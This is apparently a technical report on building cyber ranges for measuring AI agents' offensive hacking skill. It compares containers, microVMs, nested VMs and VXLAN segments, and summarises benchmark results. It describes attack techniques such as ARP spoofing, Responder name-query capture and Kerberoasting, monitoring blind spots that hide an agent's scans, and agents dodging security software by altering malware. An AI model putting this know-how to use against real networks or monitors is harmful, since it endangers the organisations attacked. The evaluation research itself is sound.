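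Microsoft's *Virtual networks FAQ* describes Azure's networks as layer-3 overlays and states that "Azure does not support any Layer 2 semantics." Azure blocks broadcast and multicast, and it provides DHCP itself. It forwards packets only by IP address, according to *Azure Networking 101* (2020). *AWS Networking 101* states that the hardware addresses in a machine's ARP table have no meaning in Azure.

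| | Amazon EC2 | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers an ARP request for a neighbor | Amazon, with the neighbor's hardware address | Google, even for unused addresses | Azure, with an address that isn't the neighbor's |
| Broadcast | Not delivered | Not delivered | Blocked |
| Multicast | Only through Transit Gateway | Not delivered | Blocked |

If an evaluator rents each Windows host separately to keep Credential Guard working, an agent will have no broadcast traffic to attack. Companies that run their servers in the cloud have the same limits, so such a range represents a cloud server network fairly well but an office network poorly.

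### What a defender misses

Layer-2 attacks are often easy to spot by watching the segment. An ARP scan produces a burst of requests for consecutive addresses, and ARP spoofing makes one IP address jump between two hardware addresses. Security teams on AWS can use Traffic Mirroring to copy a machine's network traffic to a monitoring system, but AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists ARP and DHCP among the kinds of traffic it can't copy.

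A monitoring system that depends on Traffic Mirroring would therefore miss an agent's ARP scan. If the evaluator scores stealth, the agent would seem stealthier than it was.

In a nested range, Traffic Mirroring misses much more because frames between two guests in the same rented machine never reach that machine's own network card. The evaluator should put the sensor on the Linux bridge, where it can record every frame, including ARP and DHCP.

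### Keeping a segment inside one rented machine

The simplest way to get a real layer-2 segment in the cloud is to put all its hosts inside one rented machine, on a Linux bridge. The provider never handles traffic on that bridge, so the provider's broadcast rules don't apply.

The method works as long as one machine is big enough. Rogers, in *Building a Cloud in the Cloud*, describes an AWS team that ran virtual machines this way with CloudStack, open-source software for running a private cloud. A single EC2 machine could hold a couple of dozen VMs, but the team needed hundreds. The 20-host company in the earlier example would probably fit on one.

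A larger range can often use several rented machines without stretching a segment across them. Routers don't forward broadcasts, so two segments of a company exchange only IP packets. An evaluator can put the whole office segment in one rented machine and the whole server segment in another, with a router in each, and the provider carries the IP packets between them. On Amazon, the evaluator has to turn off a check that normally stops a machine from forwarding packets for others, as Rogers does for the team's router.

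### Extending a segment with VXLAN

When a segment is too large for one rented machine, the evaluator can use VXLAN to connect bridges on several machines. VXLAN wraps each layer-2 frame in an ordinary UDP packet, which the cloud network delivers like any other. Each virtual network, or segment, has a 24-bit identifier, which allows about 16 million segments (Wanguhu, 2012, *VXLAN*).

When many copies of a range run at once, each segment that crosses between machines needs its own number, so 122 runs with three such segments each need 366 numbers. If two runs share a number and can reach each other's hosts, a name query from one can reach the agent in the other, and that agent may steal a password from a company outside its own run.

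On each rented machine, the evaluator creates a VXLAN interface and plugs it into the bridge next to the guests' taps. A broadcast then travels as follows:

1. A guest sends the frame, and its local bridge floods it to every other port, including the VXLAN interface.
2. The rented machine's kernel adds the segment number and wraps the frame in a UDP packet.
3. It sends a copy to every other rented machine that has part of the segment.
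4. Each of those machines removes the wrapping and passes the frame to its own bridge, which floods it to the local guests.

Each receiving machine also records which rented machine the frame came from. When one of its guests replies, the reply has a single destination hardware address, so the kernel sends it only to that rented machine.

Step 3 requires a list of the other machines. Rogers thought a hand-written list would be too hard to maintain and used multicast instead. Each machine sends one packet to a group address, and Amazon's Transit Gateway makes the copies. Azure and Google Cloud don't support multicast, so evaluators there have to list the other machines or use software that manages the list. Azure also blocks two common wrapping formats, GRE and IP-in-IP, but allows UDP, which VXLAN uses.

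Copying broadcasts takes little network capacity at this scale. Suppose a segment spans ten rented machines and an agent sends ARP requests for 253 addresses. Without multicast, the kernel sends nine copies of each request, for a total of 2,277 packets and less than 300 kilobytes. The copying becomes a burden in data centers with thousands of machines on a segment.

The wrapping adds 50 bytes to every frame: 14 for a new Ethernet header, 20 for an IP header, 8 for UDP and 8 for VXLAN. On a network that carries packets of up to 1,500 bytes, the guests can then send packets of at most 1,450 bytes. If the evaluator leaves the guests at the usual 1,500, small packets get through but large ones may disappear. A login would then succeed and a file download would hang, which an agent could mistake for a firewall or a broken exploit. The evaluator can lower the packet size limit on every guest or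 raise it on the network underneath. Amazon's network can carry packets of 9,001 bytes, which is more than enough for guests that use 1,500.

VXLAN doesn't encrypt frames or check who sent them. Any machine that can send UDP packets to the right port may be able to insert frames into the range, so evaluators should accept VXLAN traffic only from their own machines. Amazon's network handles the wrapped frames as ordinary UDP packets, so Traffic Mirroring should copy them even when they carry ARP or DHCP messages. The monitoring system has to unwrap the packets to read those messages.

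### Five machines and two messages

An example network for comparing these arrangements has five machines intended to share one segment: the agent's Kali machine, two workstations, a file server and a domain controller. The first workstation sends an ARP request for the file server. Later, its user misspells a name, and the workstation broadcasts a query for it. If the machines are Linux containers or microVMs, a small program sends the two messages that Windows would otherwise send.

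In the two-server arrangements, one server runs the Kali machine and both workstations, and the other runs the file server and domain controller.

| Arrangement | ARP request for the file server | Broadcast name query | Can the agent answer the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical switch | Reaches the other four machines, and the file server replies | Reaches the other four | Yes |
| Docker bridge | Same | Same | Yes |
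| Routed pods on Calico | Workstation requests only the gateway's address, and the Kubernetes server replies | Reaches no other pod | No |
| Pods with a second interface, one server | Reaches the other four, and the file server replies | Reaches the other four | Yes |
| Pods with a second interface, two unconnected servers | Reaches Kali and the second workstation, and nobody replies | Reaches Kali and the second workstation | Yes |
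| Kata pods | Same as ordinary pods on that network | Same as ordinary pods on that network | Depends on the network |
| Firecracker, one subnet per microVM | Workstation requests only the server's address, and the server replies | Reaches no other microVM | No |
| Firecracker taps on one bridge | Reaches the other four, and the file server replies | Reaches the other four | Yes |
| Five separate EC2 machines | Amazon replies for the file server | Reaches no other machine | No |
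| Five separate Google Cloud machines | Google replies, for the file server or for the gateway | Reaches no other machine | No |
| Five separate Azure machines | Azure replies | Reaches no other machine | No |
| Nested VMs on one bridge | Reaches the other four, and the file server replies | Reaches the other four | Yes |
| Nested VMs on two servers joined by VXLAN | Reaches the other four, two of them through one wrapped copy, and the file server replies | Reaches the other four, two of them through one wrapped copy | Yes |

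The workstation can open the file share in every arrangement except the one with two unconnected servers. An evaluator who tests only connectivity between hosts will therefore find the broken segment but miss the five arrangements where the agent can never receive a name query.

The table also shows that the choice between containers, microVMs and full VMs matters little for layer-2 and broadcast traffic. Firecracker appears twice with opposite results, as do pods. Full VMs on a nested bridge behave like containers on a Docker bridge, and full VMs that a provider connects behave like pods on Calico.

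### What a bridge leaves out

A Linux bridge forwards frames like a basic switch, but companies buy switches with more features. Many can check ARP replies against the addresses the DHCP server assigned and drop the false ones. They can also accept DHCP offers only from the real server's port, or block traffic for devices that haven't logged in. On a plain bridge, ARP spoofing succeeds every time, so an agent may get credit for an attack that a well-configured office switch would stop. Filters like OpenStack's can imitate the first two protections.

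A company switch is also a computer that an intruder can attack, with a management page, an administrator password, and its own software flaws. A Linux bridge has none of these, and its settings are on the server, where the agent can't reach them. Some manufacturers offer virtual versions of their switches, which an evaluator can run as full VMs between the other hosts. These include the login page and configuration language, but not the faults of the physical hardware.

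Evaluators can reproduce only some virtual LAN faults. Companies use virtual LANs to divide one physical switch into several segments, and each frame between switches carries a tag with its segment's number. A common mistake is to leave an office wall socket configured as a trunk, a port that carries every segment's tagged frames. An intruder who plugs in there can join any segment. According to CNI, its bridge plugin supports both trunk ports and ports limited to one virtual LAN, so an evaluator can copy this mistake. Other attacks depend on how a particular manufacturer's switches negotiate with each other or handle a frame with two tags, and a single Linux bridge doesn't reproduce that behavior.

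None of the arrangements in the table includes a Wi-Fi radio. An intruder near a real office might crack the wireless password or set up a fake access point with the company's network name. Evaluators can build exercises of this kind with a Linux module that simulates Wi-Fi cards, but they need a kernel that can load the module and have to connect the simulated radios themselves.

Ordinary background traffic may be the hardest thing to imitate. On an office segment, printers broadcast their presence, laptops join and leave, and old software keeps sending queries for servers that the company removed years ago. An intruder can learn a lot just by listening. In a range with 20 idle hosts, the same intruder might hear almost nothing for an hour, and the first name query would probably be the one the evaluator planted. Replaying traffic recorded on a real network makes the segment noisier, but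 no workstation is behind the recorded queries, so if an agent answers one, no login attempt follows.

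## Does the choice change what AI agents are measured to do?

Evaluators could answer this question directly by running the same attack scenario on two substrates and comparing the scores. Each of the main published evaluations uses only containers or only full VMs, so none provides this comparison.

Comparing scores from different ranges is no substitute for a controlled test of the virtualization method. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that its attacking agent captured 41% of the flags on MHBench, an open-source range platform, but took over the whole domain in every military-grade exercise it tried. The scenarios were different, and the agent had 60 minutes for each MHBench scenario but no time limit in the exercises, so these results don't show that the more elaborate ranges were easier.

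The same paper also has a better comparison, which keeps the range fixed and changes only the defense. On two MHBench scenarios, one with 6 hosts and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when nobody defended the network and none when the best arrangement of AI defenders did. Nobody seems to have compared substrates this way, so the available evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of what agents do on each kind of range, and whether their successes and failures involve anything that containers lack.

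### A thousand ranges made of containers

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that joins existing vulnerable containers into multi-step ranges. The software sets up every host as a Linux container, using Docker and ContainerLab, a tool for building container networks.

The software began with 257 containers, each with one known vulnerability. An AI agent attacked each container and recorded what an intruder needs for the attack and what the intruder gains, such as the ability to run commands or read files. This worked for 239 containers. The software then looked for sets of three in which breaking into a public server would let an intruder attack an internal one, and then a third server deeper in the network. It considered 23,789 combinations, rejected most without building them, and built 1,840 ranges.

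A second agent then tried to complete each range using instructions for the individual attacks. It completed 1,148 ranges (62.4%), which became the benchmark. These contain 287 different attack routes, each in four networks with about 7 to 50 visible hosts.

In an audit of 150 of the accepted ranges, the vulnerabilities in 146 still had their original effect, so joining the containers together rarely broke the vulnerabilities. But the audit compared each vulnerability with the original container, not with the same software on an ordinary server, so it couldn't detect differences that were already in the container.

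Four models then attempted the ranges, with one hour and 300 turns allowed for each run. In the first three columns of results below, the agent was told the network layout, the services, their published vulnerabilities and any passwords it needed. In the last column, it was told only its goal and the address of the entry host.

| Model | Took the entry host | Finished the route | Failed after taking the entry host | Finished with only the entry address |
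|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The fourth column counts only runs in which the agent took over the entry host. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of these runs failed later, so agents often got into the network but couldn't get all the way through it.

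These results show that container ranges can be hard enough to separate agents. The paper uses a cautious 16-percentage-point margin of error for the difference between two models. Kimi-K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is within that margin, but its leads over DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Luna are 19.5 and 32.2 points. However, the models in the table are weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the same ranges may not separate the newest agents as well.

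Containers also made it practical to test four models on 1,148 ranges with three amounts of information. That made 13,776 runs, compared with 122 in AISI's July exercise.

But the way Jiang and colleagues chose vulnerabilities limits what the benchmark can show about substrates. Every vulnerability had to be in a network service and have an effect that a program could check over the network. These criteria favor attacks that work well in containers. They exclude a kernel flaw that an intruder can use only after logging in, and an attack in which the intruder waits for a Windows computer to broadcast a name query. Jiang and colleagues also state that the benchmark doesn't cover Windows domains.

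An agent's score could therefore be accurate for these attack routes but poorly predict how it would do on a company's Windows network. Moving the same routes to full VMs wouldn't fix this, because the routes would still contain only attacks on Linux services.

### Why agents failed in AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues built AgentCyberRange, a set of eight container ranges. An agent starts outside with the addresses of one or more entry hosts and tries to take over as many hosts as it can in 500 steps or two hours. It proves that it has taken over a host by leaving a file there. On some targets, the file must be in the administrator's directory.

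GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the highest average success rate, at 31.7% over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, not counting 12 runs that stopped because the model refused to continue for safety reasons. The other four models averaged between 5.7% and 13.0%. When GPT-5.5 also received the network layout and details of the weaknesses, its average rose to 46.3%.

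Many failures had little to do with containers. Agents spent a lot of their time on hosts with no exploitable weakness. In one range, they broke into a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led to the next server. They would probably have missed the same passwords if the wiki had run on a full VM.

Some successes also seem not to depend on the substrate. In one run, GPT-5.5 became administrator on two hosts, first through a database reachable only from inside the host and then through a program that Linux allowed to run with administrator rights. Neither attack needed a kernel flaw, so both should work on a full VM with the same software and settings.

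Agents had fewer ways to attack the kernel because all the containers, including the agent's attack machine, shared the test server's Ubuntu 5.15 kernel.

The attack machine also had Responder, a program that answers Windows name queries and records the login attempts that follow. Since the ranges had no Windows domain, an agent that used Responder would probably have received no queries, even with a working layer-2 network.

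Evaluators can still include defenses in container-based ranges and test whether an agent can keep its access. Some ranges restart hosts during a run, so the agent needs a way to get back in. Others have security software that deletes suspicious files, and agents sometimes got around it by changing their malicious programs. These features are more limited than what a full VM can provide, but they show that evaluators can close part of the gap by writing software.

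The study also shows how much chance affects a score. On a message server, GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt using a ready-made exploit and succeeded in another by writing its own. Its success rate averaged 31.7%, but was 43.9% when a target counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If an evaluator ran each substrate only once, a difference of this size between substrates could easily be luck.

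### Do agents use Windows and broadcast attacks?

In runs on GOAD, agents tried some of the attacks that containers rule out, so the features missing from containers could affect agents' scores.

Happe and Cito ran an agent on GOAD six times, for two hours each, with OpenAI's o1 planning the attack and GPT-4o choosing the commands. The agent took over at least one account in every run, and five different accounts across the six runs. Its Kali machine was on the same network segment as the Windows servers, so it could receive their broadcasts.

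The table lists some of the attacks in these runs and shows whether a range built from Linux containers could support them, using Samba where a domain controller is needed.

| Attack | Possible with Linux containers? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Searching shared folders for passwords | Yes, with Samba | Read several files, and found the password in one script whenever it analyzed that script |
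| AS-REP roasting | Probably, with Samba | Obtained and cracked at least one password |
| Kerberoasting | Probably, with Samba | Tried it in every run, but about two-thirds of the commands from its main tool failed |
| Collecting login attempts with Responder | Only if a program imitates the Windows queries and logins | Collected password hashes and tried to crack them |
| PrintNightmare | No, because it is a flaw in Windows code | Looked for the flaw |

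AS-REP roasting works on accounts where an administrator has turned off the usual check at the start of a login. Anyone can then ask the domain controller for a message partly encrypted with a key derived from the user's password, and crack the password offline, as in Kerberoasting. Both attacks exploit the login system's design and settings, so they may not need real Windows.

The agent used the Responder attack, which depends on a shared network segment, but Happe and Cito don't report how often it worked or how many accounts it produced. Responder isn't among the agent's 15 most-used commands, the least common of which ran 17 times across the six runs. GOAD also offered other ways to get a first account, so without broadcasts the agent would have lost one method but might still have taken over the same number of accounts.

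None of the six runs included pass-the-hash, the attack that Credential Guard is meant to make harder, so turning on Credential Guard would probably have had little effect on these scores. The effect may be larger for newer agents, since o1 and GPT-4o are both from 2024 and more than a third of the agent's commands were invalid.

The program that runs the agent also affects whether a broadcast attack can work, because it limits how long each command can run. GOAD's simulated users are active at least every five minutes, and Happe and Cito let each command run for ten minutes, long enough for Responder to catch a query. With a one-minute limit, Responder would often have stopped before any query arrived, and the evaluator might have blamed the network or the agent.

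dos Santos tested newer models on GOAD in October 2026 with NeuroSploit, a program that includes a dedicated agent for answering Windows name queries. NeuroSploit covered 96–100% of the attack techniques in the test, while models working without it covered 21–54%. dos Santos developed the program and tested it alone, so these figures deserve some caution. But they suggest that the software around a model can affect its score a great deal, and anyone comparing substrates needs to keep that software the same.

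The Windows hosts in this test were full VMs, but the attack tools ran in a Docker container without direct access to the host's network. A container set up this way normally can't receive broadcasts from the VMs' segment. Unless the container had another connection to that segment, the agent for name queries couldn't have worked. The attacker's placement can therefore make a layer-2 attack impossible to test, even when every target is a full VM.

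### Are container scores too low or too high?

Containers could make an agent's score too low by removing ways to attack. An agent that would have used a kernel flaw, a Windows flaw or a broadcast query has to find another route, which may not exist.

The size of this effect depends on how often the missing route would let an agent succeed in a run it would otherwise fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs on a container range. If full VMs offer another route that turns one in three of the failed runs into successes, its score rises to 60% (0.40 + 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.60). If the route does so for only one in 20, the score rises to 43%, and an evaluator would need thousands of runs to detect the difference.

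The loss is probably smaller on a network like GOAD, where agents have many ways in, than on one like Zero Energy, where the agent starts without a login and AISI planted no route. A range with a single planned route may show no loss, because its builder will have chosen attacks that work on the substrate. The score is then correct for that route but doesn't show whether the agent could have used others.

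Full VMs don't provide every attack route either. Happe and Cito's replication report lists attacks that almost succeeded. In one, the agent prepared a phishing campaign against the company's employees, but the range had no outgoing mail server and no real users to answer. The scenario's design caused this gap, and an evaluator could add a mail server and simulated users to either a VM range or a container range.

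Containers could also make a score too high by leaving out obstacles. Ghanem, for example, complains about flat container networks, where one scan reveals everything. If the obstacles on a full-VM range stop one in three of the attacks that succeed on containers, an agent that scores 60% on containers would score 40% on the full-VM range.

Jiang and colleagues measured one such obstacle by adding hosts that weren't on the attack route. Increasing the number of visible hosts from about 7 to about 50 lowered the four models' success rates by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points and raised their median number of tool calls by 51–74%. The paper's cautious margins of error include no effect on success, but all four models' success rates fell at every increase in network size, which makes a real effect more likely.

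These extra hosts were containers, and both container benchmarks had separate network segments, so a simple network is often the builder's choice rather than a limit of containers. Active defenders had a much larger effect than extra hosts in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and full VMs make it easier to give defenders ordinary security software. Whether it uses containers or VMs, a range without defenders may overstate what an agent could do against a well-defended company.

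Containers can also add shortcuts that raise an agent's score without any increase in its skill. For example, web applications may run as administrator, or a shared kernel may give an intruder access to every host at once.

Using containers can make an agent's score too low or too high, and the two errors can cancel out. For example, an agent might succeed in 50% of runs on containers. Full VMs might add a route that lets one in five of the failed runs succeed and an obstacle that makes one in five of the successful runs fail. The score would still be 50%, but the agent would succeed in different runs and by different methods. Evaluators therefore need to compare the attack steps as well as the final scores.

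For attacks on Linux web applications and other network services, the choice of substrate seems most likely to make only a small difference to scores, because the agents' main difficulties were searching, choosing targets and using what they found. A range made only of Linux containers can't run many of the attacks used against Windows networks, so its score, high or low, provides little information about an agent's ability to carry them out.

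### Running one scenario on two substrates

An experiment to settle the question for Linux would run the same agent through the same scenario on two versions of the range, one with every host as an ordinary container and the other with every host as a full VM. The scenario should have several routes to the goal, including some that work on both versions, one that needs a kernel flaw, and one that needs a normal server's background services, such as a scheduled job that runs as administrator. Otherwise the experiment would miss the differences it is meant to measure.

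The evaluator would then:

1. Build both versions with the same application versions, files, passwords, addresses and firewall rules, and connect both sets of hosts to Linux bridges.
2. Try every planned attack by hand on both versions, and record which ones work.
3. Use the same model, agent software, prompt, attack machine and budget for every run.
4. Alternate between the versions in random order, so that a change in the model provider's service affects both equally.
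5. Decide in advance which failures count as faults in the range, and repeat only those runs.
6. Record the routes the agent tried as well as whether it reached the goal.

The second step matters because a range can appear to work while its attack route is broken. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, 190 of 200 ranges started correctly, but an agent with instructions completed only 120 of them, even after extra attempts. The evaluator should repair accidental faults, such as a wrong database password, but leave the differences that the experiment is meant to study, such as the kernel exploit failing in a container because the host has a patch.

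The prompts for both versions have to give the agent the same information, because that information can change its score far more than the type of virtualization might. Kimi-K3's success rate rose from 15.4% when it was given only the entry address to 55.7% when it was given full details. The prompts should also describe the environment in the same words, since agents may behave differently when they think they are in a test.

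A matched budget should limit the number of turns, with a generous time limit as a backup. Kimi-K3's median run on the largest networks took 56.7 minutes, close to the one-hour limit. If commands took slightly longer on full VMs, some runs would fail only because they ran out of time. Evaluators can report a separate result with a strict time limit if they want the comparison to include the substrate's speed.

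### How many runs would it take?

Suppose the true success rate is 40% on one version and 60% on the other. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The usual approximate formula for the number of runs on each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much results vary by luck, and the last is the square of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The result is roughly 95 runs on each version, or 190 in total. If each run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the experiment would cost about $32,000.

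Smaller differences require many more runs. Detecting a change from 45% to 55% takes about 390 runs on each version. If an evaluator did 95 runs on each version and got equal scores of about 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 14 points in each direction. The evaluator could rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

Repeating one scenario 95 times also gives little information about other scenarios. An evaluator could instead rebuild the 287 attack routes from *RangeFactory* with full VMs, then run the agent once on the original and once on the rebuilt version of each route. These 574 runs would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 12 points, or a smaller one if the agent tends to get the same result on both versions of a route. But these routes involve only network services, so the evaluator would still need separate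 scenarios for kernel flaws and background services.

A difference between containers and full VMs could come from the separate kernels or from the complete Linux system on each VM. The evaluator can distinguish these causes with four versions of the range:

| | Image with one application | Complete Linux system |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel | Docker containers | LXC containers |
| Own kernel | Kata pods | MicroVMs or full VMs |

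With 48 runs on each version (192 in total), the evaluator could compare 96 runs with a shared kernel against 96 with separate kernels. The same runs could also be used to compare 96 with application images against 96 with complete systems. This takes hardly more resources than the simple experiment, but it would need more runs to show whether separate kernels matter only when the hosts also have complete Linux systems.

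Layer-2 traffic needs a separate experiment because the network connection matters more here than the kernel. The evaluator could use the same Windows VMs in both versions, connecting them with a bridge in one and a routed network without broadcasts in the other. The agent should start without an account, and the computers should regularly send name queries and attempt logins. Game of Active Directory already produces this traffic, but the evaluator should remove some of the easier ways to get a first account. Otherwise, an agent that can't use the broadcast attack can use AS-REP roasting instead, and the scores may not show the difference.
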